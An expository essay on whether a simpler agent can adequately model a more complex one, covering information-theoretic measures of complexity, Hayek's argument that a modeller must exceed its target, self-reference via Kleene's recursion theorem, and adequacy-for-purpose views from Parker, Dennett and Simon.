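# Whether a simpler agent can adequately model a more complex one

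## What it means to be simpler, and what makes a model adequate

Philosophers, information theorists, computer scientists and students of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things) have all asked whether an agent with limited memory, computing time or senses can adequately model something more complex than itself. A simple example is a pocket calculator used to model a four-litre container of gas, with 10^23 molecules at 300 kelvin (about 27 °C). If each molecule is treated as a point, a full description of the gas at one moment takes three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity, or 6 × 10^23 numbers in all. The calculator can store perhaps a dozen, but it can still compute the pressure from the ideal gas law, P = NkT/V, where N is the number of molecules, T the temperature, V the volume and k a physical constant. The result is about 103,500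 pascals, a little above ordinary atmospheric pressure, and a gauge on the container would show nearly the same.

Whether the calculator is much simpler than the gas, and whether it models the gas well enough, depends on what "simpler" and "well enough" mean. Writers on the subject use several meanings of each, often without saying which.

The target is the system that someone wants to know about, here the gas. The modeller is the agent that builds and uses the model, here a person with a calculator. Since the person only presses the keys, the capacity that matters is the calculator's. A state is a complete description of a system at one moment, at the level of detail under discussion. A physicist who follows individual molecules and an engineer who reads gauges therefore mean different things by the state of the same gas. To the physicist, the engineer's "300 kelvin, four litres" is a summary,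 a description that merges a vast number of states into one.

According to Marvin Minsky's *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965), an object A* is a model of an object A for an observer B to the extent that B can use A* to answer the questions about A that interest B. Minsky thought that any definition that leaves out the observer ends up circular or relies on vague talk about "essential features". By his definition, the gas law is a good model for an engineer who wants to know whether a container will burst, but hardly a model at all for someone who wants to know whether one particular molecule will hit the left wall in the next microsecond.

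### Four senses of "more complex"

The plainest way to compare two systems is to count the states each can be in. A light switch has two and a row of n coins has 2^n. The counts soon get out of hand, so information theorists take logarithms, and they also allow for some states being likelier than others. The result is entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x)

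A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads two times in three has less, 0.918 bits, because an observer who always bets on heads is usually right. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2004) explains that the best code for reporting the outcomes of a source with entropy H needs, on average, between H and H + 1 bits per outcome.

Entropy is a property of a source, though, and doesn't measure the complexity of any single output. A doorbell that plays one of two recordings has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however long and intricate the recordings are. The complexity of the recordings themselves can be measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints an object and then halts. (The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, since a program in one language can include a translator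 for another.) A string of 2^20 zeros, about a million, has a Kolmogorov complexity of roughly 29 bits plus the length of a small fixed program. Writing down the number of zeros takes 20 of those bits, and marking where that number ends takes about 9.

The same bound holds for the first 2^20 binary digits of π. They look random, and someone who did not recognise them would guess the next digit no better than chance, but a short program prints them all. Most strings have no such program. Grünwald and Vitányi show, by counting the available programs, that at most about one string in a thousand of any given length has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. A million recorded coin tosses will therefore almost certainly have a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits. No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Finding a short program for a target proves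 that the target is simple in this sense, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is complex, so there is no general way to calculate which of two systems has the higher Kolmogorov complexity.

The million tosses also show why the length of the shortest program is a poor guide to the difficulty of prediction, since their shortest program is long but there is nothing in them to learn. Researchers who wanted a measure of structure that ignores such noise turned to the memory a predictor needs. *Agentic Information Theory* (Crutchfield and Jurgens, 2025) describes how to group the possible pasts of a process, with two pasts in the same class if they give the same probabilities for everything that may follow. A predictor then has to remember only which class the actual past falls into, and the entropy of that class is the statistical complexity of the process. According to *What Is a Macrostate?*,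 which applies the idea to physics, no predictor that does equally well can store less.

For a fair coin, every past gives the same odds for the next toss, so there is one class and the statistical complexity is 0 bits. *Towards Quantifying Complexity with Quantum Mechanics* (2014) points out that a predictor that stored the entire past would need unlimited memory and predict no better. A cycle of eight symbols needs 3 bits, enough to record the current position in the cycle. Crutchfield and Jurgens use an example that falls between these two, a random string of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never occur in a row. After a 1, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and after a 0 it is always 1. The process therefore needs only two classes, and it spends two thirds of its time in one and a third in the other, which works out to 0.918 bits of memory.

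"Predict" here means giving the right probabilities. For the coin, these are half and half, which is the best anyone can do but not much use. A target can therefore be trivial to model in this sense even though its outcomes remain almost wholly unpredictable.

An observer's computing time also limits what it can model. Cryptographers use pseudorandom generators, short programs that stretch a small random seed into a much longer string. Suppose a 256-bit seed yields a million bits. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the whole output quickly, and the output's entropy is at most 256 bits because only the seed was uncertain. An observer without the seed could try seeds until one fits, but there are 2^256 of them, too many to try in practice. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. For observers restricted to polynomial time (the number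 of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length), the output of a secure generator has very nearly as much entropy as a truly random string of the same length. The result depends on the existence of secure generators, which cryptographers assume but have not proved. If they exist, a target can have a short program and relatively few possible outputs, yet no polynomial-time observer can predict it much better than chance.

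So whether the gas is more complex than the calculator depends on the measure of complexity. The gas has more states, and the shortest program that prints the exact arrangement of its molecules is almost certainly far too long for the calculator to hold. But the memory needed for prediction depends on what one wants to predict. Following every molecule takes an enormous amount, while predicting the pressure in a sealed container at a steady temperature takes one number. The calculator may therefore be able to predict what matters about the gas even though the gas has vastly more states. A surprising number of arguments about minds, markets and machines overlook this possibility.

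### What a summary can still tell

The calculator works from a summary, and the usual measure of how much information a summary keeps about its target is mutual information. This is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, or I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. For example, the suit of a card drawn from a full pack has an entropy of 2 bits, since there are four equally likely suits. Learning the card's colour leaves two equally likely suits, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the colour carries 1 bit of mutual information about the suit.

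Now suppose that this person goes away and thinks very hard about the colour. It will not help. The data-processing inequality is the general form of this observation. Let W be the target, X what the modeller observes of it, and M whatever the modeller computes from X without looking at W again. Then

I(W;M) ≤ I(W;X)

and this holds for any computation, including one that rolls dice along the way. The reason is that processing can keep the distinctions present in X or merge them, and once two different observations have led to the same M, nothing computed from M alone can tell them apart. Dice add variety to M, but the dice have no connection with the target and so carry no news of it.

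The algebra is short. One can count the information that X and M together carry about W in two orders, starting from X or starting from M:

I(W;X) + I(W;M|X) = I(W;M) + I(W;X|M)

I(W;M|X) is zero because M depends on W only through X, and I(W;X|M) cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. I(W;X|M) is also the exact size of the loss, which is how much more someone who already had M could have learned about the target from the observation. It is zero when the discarded detail had no bearing on W. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a similar law holds, up to some precision, for individual strings and their Kolmogorov complexities.

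A modeller who kept only the gas's pressure can therefore never compute where a given molecule was, and would have to go back and look. But the inequality doesn't show whether the lost bits matter. In a card game where only the colour counts, a player loses nothing by ignoring the suit. The inequality also counts information as present even if no one could extract it in reasonable time, and Finzi and colleagues object to this. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play using only the rules of the game and no human games. By Shannon's measure, its long computation added no information to those rules, which seems a strange account of what happened.

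### Four tasks

A model can be adequate for one task and inadequate for another, and at least four tasks are worth distinguishing. Reproducing a target means generating its behaviour state by state. Predicting it means saying in advance what some chosen quantity will be. Controlling it means choosing inputs that keep it where one wants it. Explaining it means identifying what its behaviour depends on, well enough to say what would have happened if things had been different.

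What a model of the gas must include depends on whether it is meant to reproduce, predict, control or explain. Reproducing the gas takes all 6 × 10^23 numbers and the laws of motion, whereas predicting its pressure takes only three measured quantities and a constant. Controlling the pressure can take even less, since a relief valve that opens above a set level will keep the container from bursting without using a gas law or making a forecast. An explanation of why the pressure doubles when the absolute temperature doubles is that faster molecules hit the walls both harder and more often. This explanation requires molecules, which the calculator's formula includes only as a number, but it doesn't require the position of any particular molecule.

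Reproduction is more demanding than prediction in some cases and less demanding in others, so it can't be ranked as the hardest task. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) describes a sequence that begins with a long random string and continues with 0s forever. Any program that reproduces it from the start must contain the whole random string, but a predictor that always outputs "0" is about as simple as a program can be, and it makes no mistakes once the random string ends. With a detective novel, generating the text can take less reasoning than predicting it. Finzi and colleagues, discussing a remark by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, point out that an author may choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, while a reader who wants to predict the name on the last page has to work it out from the evidence.

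### The two main views

The economist Friedrich Hayek held that a modeller must be more complex than whatever it explains. Another view, which philosophers of science call adequacy for purpose, is that a model far simpler than its target is good enough if it does what its user needs it to do.

For the pressure of a gas the second view looks plainly correct. But a gas is an obliging target, with a huge number of near-identical parts that take no notice of the calculator. The disagreement lives elsewhere, mostly on these points:

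- Whether the modeller faces one target or must cope with every target up to some level of complexity. A simple predictor can be lucky in the first situation.
- How much of a target a controller has to represent. The relief valve suggests very little, but it has only one kind of disturbance to deal with.
- Which details the summary loses. Molecular positions average out, and plenty of other details do not.
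- Whether the obstacle is memory or computing time, since a modeller may hold all the relevant information and be unable to work out its consequences before they arrive.
- What happens when the target is itself a capable agent, perhaps one that reasons better than the modeller and has its own model of the modeller.
- Whether the modeller can notice what it has left out. At high enough density the ideal gas law gives badly wrong pressures, and the calculator will display one of these as promptly as it displays a right one.

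## The view that a modeller must be more complex than its target

The economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Sensory Order* (1952) ends with an argument that no agent can fully explain anything as complex as itself. Hayek had drafted the book's theory of the mind by 1920, and he first put the argument into print in 1943, according to Lewis (2017) in *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought*. His opponents were behaviourist psychologists and physicalist philosophers, who wanted the science of human action to drop words such as "belief" and "purpose" and describe everything in physical terms. Hayek thought economics had to begin with what people believe about their circumstances, so he had a reason to show that nobody could ever fully replace such words with physical descriptions.

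### Explaining as sorting

In Hayek's demanding sense of the word, a person explains an event by forming a model of it in the brain from parts whose behaviour in various circumstances they already know. The model shows which elements the result depended on. Lewis (2016), who examined the drafts of the book, found that Hayek drew on Kenneth Craik, one of the founders of cybernetics, for this account.

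Hayek complained that discussions of models in the brain usually did not say what the parts of such a model are. He held that they are classes. An incoming nerve impulse sets off further impulses, which he called its "following", and the brain treats two events as the same when they have the same following. An impulse's following can also depend on which other impulses arrive with it. The brain builds a model by letting several impulses, each already classified, act together. For Hayek, then, model-building is the classification of many things at once, so any limit on what a system can classify also limits what it can explain.

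He then tried to prove that a classifier must be more complex than what it classifies, by counting. The complexity of an object, on his measure, is the number of headings under which the apparatus classifies it. Suppose a machine sorts parcels by ten yes-or-no features, such as heavy or light and fragile or sturdy. Each parcel then has a complexity of 10. But a machine that responds differently to any two parcels that differ in any feature needs a separate response for every combination, or 2^10 = 1,024 responses. Hayek took this number of classes as the complexity of the apparatus, and 1,024 is far more than 10. (The formula in the book is 2^(n+1), which would give 2,048. The right number for n independent yes-or-no features is 2^n, but the slip makes no difference to the argument.)

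The same holds for attributes with more than two values. If each of m attributes can take n values, any one object belongs to at most m classes, but the apparatus needs n^m responses. Four attributes with ten values each would require 10,000 responses.

Hayek illustrated this view with two machines. The first sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond to many. The second is a calculating machine that can show numbers up to 999,999,999. There are 500,000,000 pairs of different numbers that add up to that number, and nearly as many that add up to the one below it, so the number of distinct calculations the machine can perform is far greater than the highest number it can show.

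Hayek concluded that an agent can explain only objects less complex than itself, and that a human brain can therefore never fully explain a human brain. A more complex brain built on the same principle might explain ours but not itself, and the same limit would apply to any brain more complex still. He thought the limit also applied to explaining a single thought. Each mental event, he held, gets its character from its relations to all the others, so nobody could explain one in purely physical terms without explaining the whole mind. He believed that the forces at work in the rest of nature also produce mental events, but that human scientists would still have to use mental terms, a position he called "practical dualism".

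Marsh (2010), in *Hayek*, gives a sympathetic account of the view that the mind by its nature cannot fully understand its own workings. *Beyond Complexity* (2011) reports a common view that *The Sensory Order* demonstrates this. Whether it does depends heavily on how complexity is counted.

### Two units in one comparison

A panel of ten two-way switches provides a check on Hayek's argument that is independent of the published commentary. The panel has a complexity of 10 if it is described as Hayek describes an object, because it falls under ten headings. It has a complexity of 1,024 if it is described as he describes an apparatus, because it has that many possible settings. The same panel therefore seems to be about a hundred times more complex as an apparatus than as an object.

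A second panel of ten switches can classify the first by copying it switch for switch. It then responds differently to each of the first panel's 1,024 settings, which is all that Hayek requires of a classifier. Both panels have ten switches and 1,024 settings, so a gap in complexity appears only when one is counted in switches and the other in settings.

Hayek wanted to rule out a system classifying its equal, but his argument does not do so even if he meant to compare the apparatus with one particular object, which is in only one state. Some of his wording supports that reading. But a panel of ten switches has 1,024 possible responses, and classifying another such panel takes 1,024 responses, so one panel can classify the other. The same is true of two equally complex brains. If classifier and target are measured in the same unit, the argument shows only that the classifier needs at least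 as much capacity as the target, and if they are measured in different units, a classifier that is merely equal to its target still meets Hayek's condition.

The calculating machine example has a related flaw. A nine-digit number takes about 30 bits to store, and a pair takes about 60. The machine can perform some 2.5 × 10^17 different additions on such pairs without exceeding its limit, but it holds only one pair at a time and uses the same small circuit for every addition. A device may therefore need far fewer parts than the number of things it can do.

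Fiori (2009), in *Hayek's Theory on Complexity and Knowledge*, makes a different criticism of Hayek's measure. In his essays on complex phenomena, Hayek measured complexity mainly by the number of variables that a theory must contain. Fiori objects that even very elementary structures can have many variables, and that the connections between the parts do more to explain how an organised system behaves. Fiori also argues that the level of analysis determines which variables are relevant, and therefore how many there are.

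This also bears on *The Sensory Order*, where Hayek says he counts only the properties by which the apparatus classifies the object. By that rule, a brain that someone classifies under three headings has a complexity of 3. His limit would then apply, at most, to someone who wanted to classify a brain under every heading there is.

### What survives of the argument

Two weaker claims are true. The first is that a modeller holding a complete, uncompressed record of its target's state must be larger than that record, because it also needs parts that read the record, work out what comes next and pass on the answer. In the example above, the second panel used all ten of its switches for the copy and had none left to do anything with it. A machine needs a 20-bit address just to specify which of a million stored bits to read.

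A modeller may not have to be much larger than its target, although Hayek's count suggested an exponential gap between them. A program of a few thousand bits could read and update a record of a million bits, which would make the modeller less than one per cent larger than the record it stores.

Compression can also allow a modeller to be simpler than its target. If a million lamps are all wired to one switch, a single bit is enough to record their state. Grünwald and Vitányi's counting argument shows that most strings of bits don't compress, but the targets that people want to model are not random strings, and many contain repeated parts or parts that move together. The modeller has to hold a usable description of the target and the means to use it. How short a usable description of a human brain could be is a question for neuroscience, and counting classes cannot settle it.

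Hayek himself makes the second claim, which is about versatility. He writes that a device that can model many different arrangements must be more complex than any one of them, because it must also represent how each element would behave in other situations. For example, a photograph of the panel with every switch up is a perfect model of that one setting and has no moving parts, but a device that can represent any setting of the panel needs ten moving parts.

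This seems to be the strongest part of Hayek's argument. A modeller does need more complexity to handle a wider range of targets. Legg has proved a theorem of this kind for programs that predict sequences, the physicist David Wolpert has proved limits on prediction that hold however powerful the predictor is, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law is the counterpart for control. But a modeller with only one target, or a few similar ones, may not need that added complexity. Also, the panel can be in all 1,024 settings, so a device that can represent them all is more versatile than any one setting but no more versatile than the panel.

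Hayek could have defended his conclusion about mental terms in another way, and Lewis finds it a little odd that he did not. In the late 1940s he read the biologists Joseph Woodger and Ludwig von Bertalanffy, who held that an organised whole has properties its parts lack in isolation. They concluded that biology needs its own laws, which the physics of separate particles cannot replace. The same reasoning would be grounds for not eliminating "belief" and "purpose". Lewis conjectures that Hayek felt no need for it because he already had the argument from complexity.

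Both arguments imply that we need mental terms to explain our own brains. On Hayek's reasoning, a sufficiently complex brain could explain ours without them, but on the biologists' reasoning it could not, since the organisation of the parts would matter just as much to a larger brain as to a smaller one. A reader can therefore reject the counting argument and still agree with Hayek that psychology is irreducible, but would then have no reason to say that a modeller must be more complex than its target.

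From 1962 Hayek also compared his argument to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Lewis points out that the comparison came almost twenty years after the argument, so Gödel is unlikely to have been its source. The theorem also doesn't fix the counting in his argument, because it is about what a system can prove and doesn't compare the size of a modeller with the size of its target.

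### A model that contains itself

Hayek has a further argument against complete self-explanation that does not depend on counting classes. People's senses partly shape the world they experience by sorting physical events into colours, sounds and so on. A complete explanation of that world would have to explain how the mind pictures it. The picture would then have to contain a picture of itself, which would have to contain a picture of that picture, and so on without end. Hayek called the idea of such a completed science a contradiction in terms.

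The regress is harmless for a rough model. A town map on a board in the town square can show the board as a dot and leave out the map on it. But Hayek was talking about a complete model, which must include every level in full.

Even there, the conclusion does not follow, because a finite object can contain a full description of itself without containing an endless nest of copies. An instruction in English gives the idea:

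Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces an exact copy of it, because it quotes one part of itself and gives a rule for rebuilding the whole from that part.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938, now known as his recursion theorem. Let f be any computable task that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some further data x. The task could be to print the program's text, to count its letters, or to search it for errors. Then there is a program e that performs this task on its own text:

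e(x) = f(e, x)

The construction takes three steps. For any program q with two inputs, let s(q) be the text of a program that runs q on q's own text together with x. Writing s(q) is clerical work, since it only means pasting the text of q in as data. Next, let g be the program that, given q and x, first writes out s(q) and then performs f on s(q) and x. Finally, let e be s(g). Running e means running g on its own text, so

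e(x) = g(g, x) = f(s(g), x) = f(e, x)

The program e stores one copy of g and rebuilds the rest of its own text when needed, which avoids the regress. This requires a fixed amount of extra text.

So self-description is not contradictory, and Hayek was wrong to think that a model of the modeller must go on forever. But the theorem does not show that a brain could obtain its own description. Program e has its description because someone built it that way, whereas a brain would have to discover its own by observation, and would change while doing so. Having a description is also not the same as having a forecast. If a program tries to find its answer by first running its own full description on the same input, that run will begin with another such run, so the regress returns and the program never finishes.

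### Hayek's two concessions

Hayek thought that people can have an "explanation of the principle" of systems as complex as themselves, which covers only the features that all phenomena of a certain kind share. Someone who understands how clockwork turns a pair of hands at a constant speed has this sort of explanation. But before building a particular clock, that person could not say exactly how fast it would run or where its hands would be at a given moment. Similarly, a scientist may know everything about how ocean waves form and travel and still be unable to predict the shape of the next one at a given place.

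*The Sensory Order* is itself an explanation of the principle, and the neuroscientist Joaquín Fuster has assessed it more or less as one. Marsh reports that Fuster found Hayek's knowledge of neural processes sketchy but thought the errors of detail did not invalidate the general model of the brain as a network that classifies by its connections.

This concession is significant because Hayek says that explaining a principle differs only in degree from explaining the detail, and that strictly speaking every explanation is only an explanation of the principle. He adds that one can usually reproduce any particular feature of interest quite closely by making the model more complex. He did not think this would let anyone predict particular thoughts from the principle of the brain, but his reason was the counting argument. Without that argument, we can't say in advance how much detail a person can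 add.

Hayek also conceded that his limit applies only when the human brain is itself the instrument of classification. He thought it logically possible that people who knew the principle on which the brain works could build a machine that fully reproduced the brain's action and predicted what it would do. He saw no more difficulty in this than in building a calculator, whose designers know the rules its answers will follow but don't know the answers until the machine produces them. *Hayek's Terra Incognita of the Mind*, an essay on his theory of mind, attributes to him the claim that neither man nor machine can ever predict the human mind, but in *The Sensory Order*, at least, he left open the possibility that a machine could.

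If such a machine is possible, then an agent can get predictions about a target that it could never model in its own head, just as the person with the pocket calculator does. Marsh makes the related point that people rely on tools, customs and institutions to do things well beyond the capacity of any one mind. Hayek might have replied that the machine, not its owner, would be doing the explaining. That matters mainly to someone who wants to understand why a brain does what it does, rather than only predict what it will do next, because the owner can't tell from a correct prediction which elements it depended on. But the owner could identify some of them by changing one element at a time and running the machine again.

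## The view that a simplified model is adequate when it serves its purpose

A tourist map leaves out almost everything in the city, and most of the omissions make it easier to use. In the essay *More accurate models can be worse*, a villain steals a hungry tourist's map and replaces it with a long book that lists every resident's home but no restaurants or sights. The villain claims to have done the tourist a favour, because the book contains far more information about the city.

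A book of residents' addresses can contain far more information than a tourist map. Suppose a city has a million residents and 200,000 buildings, and any resident could live in any building. Identifying one building in 200,000 takes about 17.6 bits, so the book contains about 17.6 million bits, while a map showing 50 restaurants and museums contains about 880. But the book has almost no mutual information with the locations of the restaurants, so it is little help to a tourist looking for somewhere to eat.

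The essay is about AI agents in which one part learns to predict the world and another uses the predictions to choose actions. Training the first part for overall accuracy can reward it for learning facts that the second will never use. Some readers replied that nobody can measure a model's accuracy without first choosing a set of questions, much as Minsky thought. One pointed out that if only the amount of information counted, a model that contained nothing but an enormous number of digits of π would rank above one that could answer any question about the real world but contained π to only 50 places.

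Extra detail can do harm even when it is relevant. Database programs use statistics about the stored data to estimate which way of running a query will use the fewest resources. Another reader of the essay reported that adding more detailed statistics occasionally makes the program choose a worse plan. This could happen, for example, if two errors had been cancelling out and the new statistics corrected only one.

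### Judging a model by its use

Philosophers of science disagree about what makes a model good. In *Model Evaluation* (2024), Wendy Parker lists accurate and comprehensive representation, relevant similarity and fitness for purpose among the possible standards. She defends a version of the last, in which a model is adequate for a purpose if a certain kind of user, applying it by a certain method in certain circumstances, is very likely to achieve that purpose.

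One of her examples is a model of storm surge, the local rise in sea level near a hurricane. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the water at particular places will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. The model can be adequate for them without reproducing the waves, as long as they would very likely get the answer right by following their usual procedure, with the power on and the climate much as it is today.

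A very faithful model can still be inadequate, because the standard includes the user and the method. Its equations may be too complicated for the user to find the explanation in them, or one of its few simplifications may amplify errors in the measurements that a particular method starts from. Parker answers the concern that this blames the model unfairly by saying that the judgment applies only to that use, and that the best remedy may be to change the method. It follows that a model too large for an agent to run with its limited memory or computing time is inadequate for that agent, however accurate it would be for another user.

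A model's speed can matter as much as its detail. Water planners for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands wanted to compare many policies against flood and drought up to 2100, under an uncertain climate, within a five-year programme. They needed a model fast enough to run many times, and they could accept coarse results. They ran the model for past years and checked, among other things, whether it correctly put the water in certain lakes above or below the level where serious damage begins.

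Modellers also leave things out on purpose. A scientist may remove a process known to operate in the target to find out how much it contributes. Making one part of a model more realistic can also make its predictions worse, because errors in different parts can offset each other.

The same model can therefore be adequate for estimating one quantity but not another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists evaluated the climate models in CMIP6, an international comparison project. They gave some models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. A single score for each model's overall likeness to the climate would not have shown this difference.

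### Patterns with errors in them

A simplified description might be useful without matching anything in the target. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that beliefs are real even though descriptions of people in terms of beliefs are imperfect. He starts with a much simpler case, six frames that each contain ten rows of 90 dots. The same program printed every frame by repeating ten black dots and then ten white ones along each row, which gives five black bars. It also added noise by printing some dots in the wrong colour, from 1 per cent of them in the cleanest frame to 50 per cent in the noisiest.

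A list of every dot's colour, which Dennett calls the bit map, takes 900 bits. The cleanest frame can be described more briefly by stating the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions. There are about nine exceptions, and picking out one dot in 900 takes about ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits. At about 10 per cent noise, this method is no shorter than the bit map. With the best code, the exceptions take on average 900 times the entropy of a single dot's error, which is about 73 bits at 1 per cent noise, 422 at 10 per cent, 730 at 25 per cent and 823 at 33 per cent, plus a little for the rule itself. At 50 per cent, they take the full 900 bits, and stating the rule no longer shortens the description.

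Dennett counts a pattern in data as real if there is a description of the data shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can find it. A one-letter name for a frame doesn't count as a short description, because a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long. By this test the bars are real in five of the frames and absent from the sixth, although the same program made it. Manolo Martínez and a co-author have since derived a related criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given another as input.

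Grünwald and Vitányi's counting argument limits how often people could find such patterns in random data. At 25 per cent noise, describing the frame as bars saves well over 100 bits, and a frame of random dots would have less than one chance in 10^30 of allowing a saving that large.

The descriptions so far have been exact, but a user can also drop the list of exceptions and expect some errors. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. Jones predicts from the bars alone in a frame with 33 per cent noise. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise. He is wrong only 5 per cent of the time, but each prediction takes him much more work. At even odds with a stake of £1, Jones makes an average of 34p a bet and Brown makes 90p. If Jones can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one, Jones earns more.

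Dennett holds that Brown's and Jones's patterns are both real. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones can answer that betting on an illusion would have left him broke. For Dennett, the choice between the patterns depends on how dangerous errors are and how much effort the user can spare. Engineers make the same choice when they use Newton's mechanics for ordinary work, although Einstein's is more accurate.

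On Dennett's criterion, a more detailed model's better predictions do not show that the simpler model was wrong about what is there. But the criterion doesn't pick out one correct simplification. Data can be divided into pattern and noise in endless ways, and Dennett accepts that two people could use different, equally real patterns and disagree about an important case, with no deeper fact to settle which description is right.

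### Why so many targets can be simplified

Whether a short description is adequate depends on the target's structure. Repetition helps, as with the million lamps wired to one switch. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, describes another helpful structure, near-decomposability, in which interactions within the parts are much stronger than interactions between them.

Simon asks the reader to imagine a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. After several hours it is nearly even within each room but still differs between rooms. After several days it is nearly even throughout the building.

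From the time when each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough. In a building with 20 rooms of eight cubicles each, 20 readings can do the work of 160. Heat that passes between two cubicles in the same room doesn't change the room's average, because one gains what the other loses. The average changes only through the walls, and once the cubicles agree, the flow through a wall depends only on the temperatures of the two rooms. With just two identical rooms, A and B, this gives

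rate of change of T_A = k(T_B − T_A)

where T_A and T_B are the average temperatures and k depends on the wall and the size of the rooms. No cubicle appears in the equation. (Such a summary is "closed", in that its present value is enough to predict its next one.) What the observer gives up is the first few hours, when someone in a cold cubicle would get no help from the room's average.

The same two properties hold approximately for any nearly decomposable system. Over short periods each part behaves almost independently of the others, and over long periods it depends on them only through aggregate values such as an average. Simon thought that describing such systems part by part loses comparatively little information.

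Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are vanishingly rare among all conceivable systems, but argues that they are common in nature. He explains why with a parable about two watchmakers whose telephones keep ringing. Each makes watches of 1,000 parts. Tempus has to start again whenever a call interrupts him. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only a little work each time. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch (a fuller calculation gives about 2,000). Simon concludes that complex things built from stable units are the ones that have had time to evolve.

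The parable gives a reason to expect complex things to have parts, but it doesn't show that the parts interact weakly once they are together. Simon relies on observation for that. In chemistry, the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together are typically eight to ten times as strong as hydrogen bonds, which often link one molecule to another. People in firms deal mostly with a few colleagues. The economy fits this pattern less well. Most prices depend on a few other prices and some overall averages, but consumption is strongly linked to nearly every industry, and Simon has to treat it as a special case.

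Weak interactions can also have large effects. *Simon on complexity* (2013) notes that the 1962 paper does not deal with non-linear causes, which are a problem for near-decomposability. In Simon's building, a small flow of heat always has a small effect. But if one room was at 67.9 °C and had sprinklers that came on at 68 °C, a little heat from next door could set them off and soak everything in the room, and a model that ignored small flows would not predict this.

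Simon suggests that important complex systems without this layered structure, if any exist, may largely escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would take more memory and calculation than we have. He leaves open whether we understand the world because it is built in layers or whether it only looks layered because we fail to notice the rest, though he thinks the first is at least half the truth. The second possibility weakens any argument from the success of simple models in science, since scientists may have been most successful with the systems that happened to suit such models.

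### When the purpose changes

A detail that is useless for one purpose may be essential for a later one, and by then the modeller may have discarded it. Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, give the example of a rain gauge, which collects an amount that depends on both rainfall and wind. A meteorologist who wants to know the rainfall can use wind data to correct the reading. Another, who already has a good estimate of the rainfall, can use the uncorrected reading to estimate the wind speed. But if the first keeps only the corrected figure, the second cannot use it to estimate the wind speed.

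A weather service with a large archive can keep the original record alongside the summary. Bokulich and Parker stress that researchers often reuse data in ways the people who collected it did not foresee, and that a dataset's history matters when someone judges whether it suits a new purpose. An agent with little memory cannot keep the whole record, so it has to guess what it will need later.

The simpler agent could try to keep whatever information would serve the most purposes, but the story of the tourist shows how this can fail. The villain next locks the tourist in a room that kills anyone who enters the wrong password, and offers a library about the room in exchange for the directory of residents. The tourist accepts. The library describes saws and poison gas in great detail, but the password is on page 152 of the directory. Staying alive is useful for almost any purpose, but the tourist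 had no reason to think the directory was the book to keep.

The problem also arises when the people who prepare data are not the people who use it. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that this separation can prevent adequacy for purpose from being a good way to evaluate data. A defender could reply that the preparer's purpose is to serve a range of likely users. This seems right, but the wider that range is, the closer the standard comes to overall accuracy, which Parker's account was meant to replace. The objection shows that an agent with uncertain future purposes has a reason to store details it can't yet use, though it doesn't show that a summary is inadequate for its present use.

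### Adequate, or only successful so far

Parker's definition of adequacy requires that success be very likely across a whole type of use, including cases that haven't happened yet. "Adequate" therefore means more than "has worked so far", even when users' past success with a model is the only evidence that it is adequate. A storm-surge model that has been right about ten storms in a row could still be inadequate, because a model that is right only 80 per cent of the time has about an 11 per cent chance of such a run.

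Besides a model's track record, knowing how it works is evidence of whether it is adequate. Anyone who knows that a climate model treats the ocean as a slab with no internal movement can tell, without testing it, that it won't show how ocean currents will change. Knowing why a model works is similarly a reason to trust it in new cases. Dennett observes that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas, because the chart accurately represents the coast and its hazards. A sailor who knows this can also tell when to stop trusting the chart, for instance after a storm has moved the sandbanks. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett notes that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns.

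Evidence that a model is adequate can still be weak where people need it most. For example, a model that predicts where radioactive material will go after a nuclear reactor accident has to be tested before any accident happens. Scientists can test it on other materials released elsewhere, but good results from flat sites only weakly support using it for a reactor among hills. In such cases, Parker advises looking for a less demanding purpose that the model does serve, such as showing what could happen instead of predicting what will. This is honest, but someone who has to decide today which towns to evacuate still needs a prediction.

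Even a well-tested model is adequate only in the circumstances specified in its definition. The storm-surge forecasters can rely on their model in a climate like today's, but they may be unable to tell from the model when the climate has changed too much for it to be reliable.

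## Predicting one complex target, every target, and oneself

The storm-surge forecasters need a model for one kind of event in one climate, whereas Hayek's claim that versatility requires complexity is about devices that must model many different things. Legg proved a precise version of that claim for programs that predict sequences, but the same paper shows that it implies little about a modeller with a single target.

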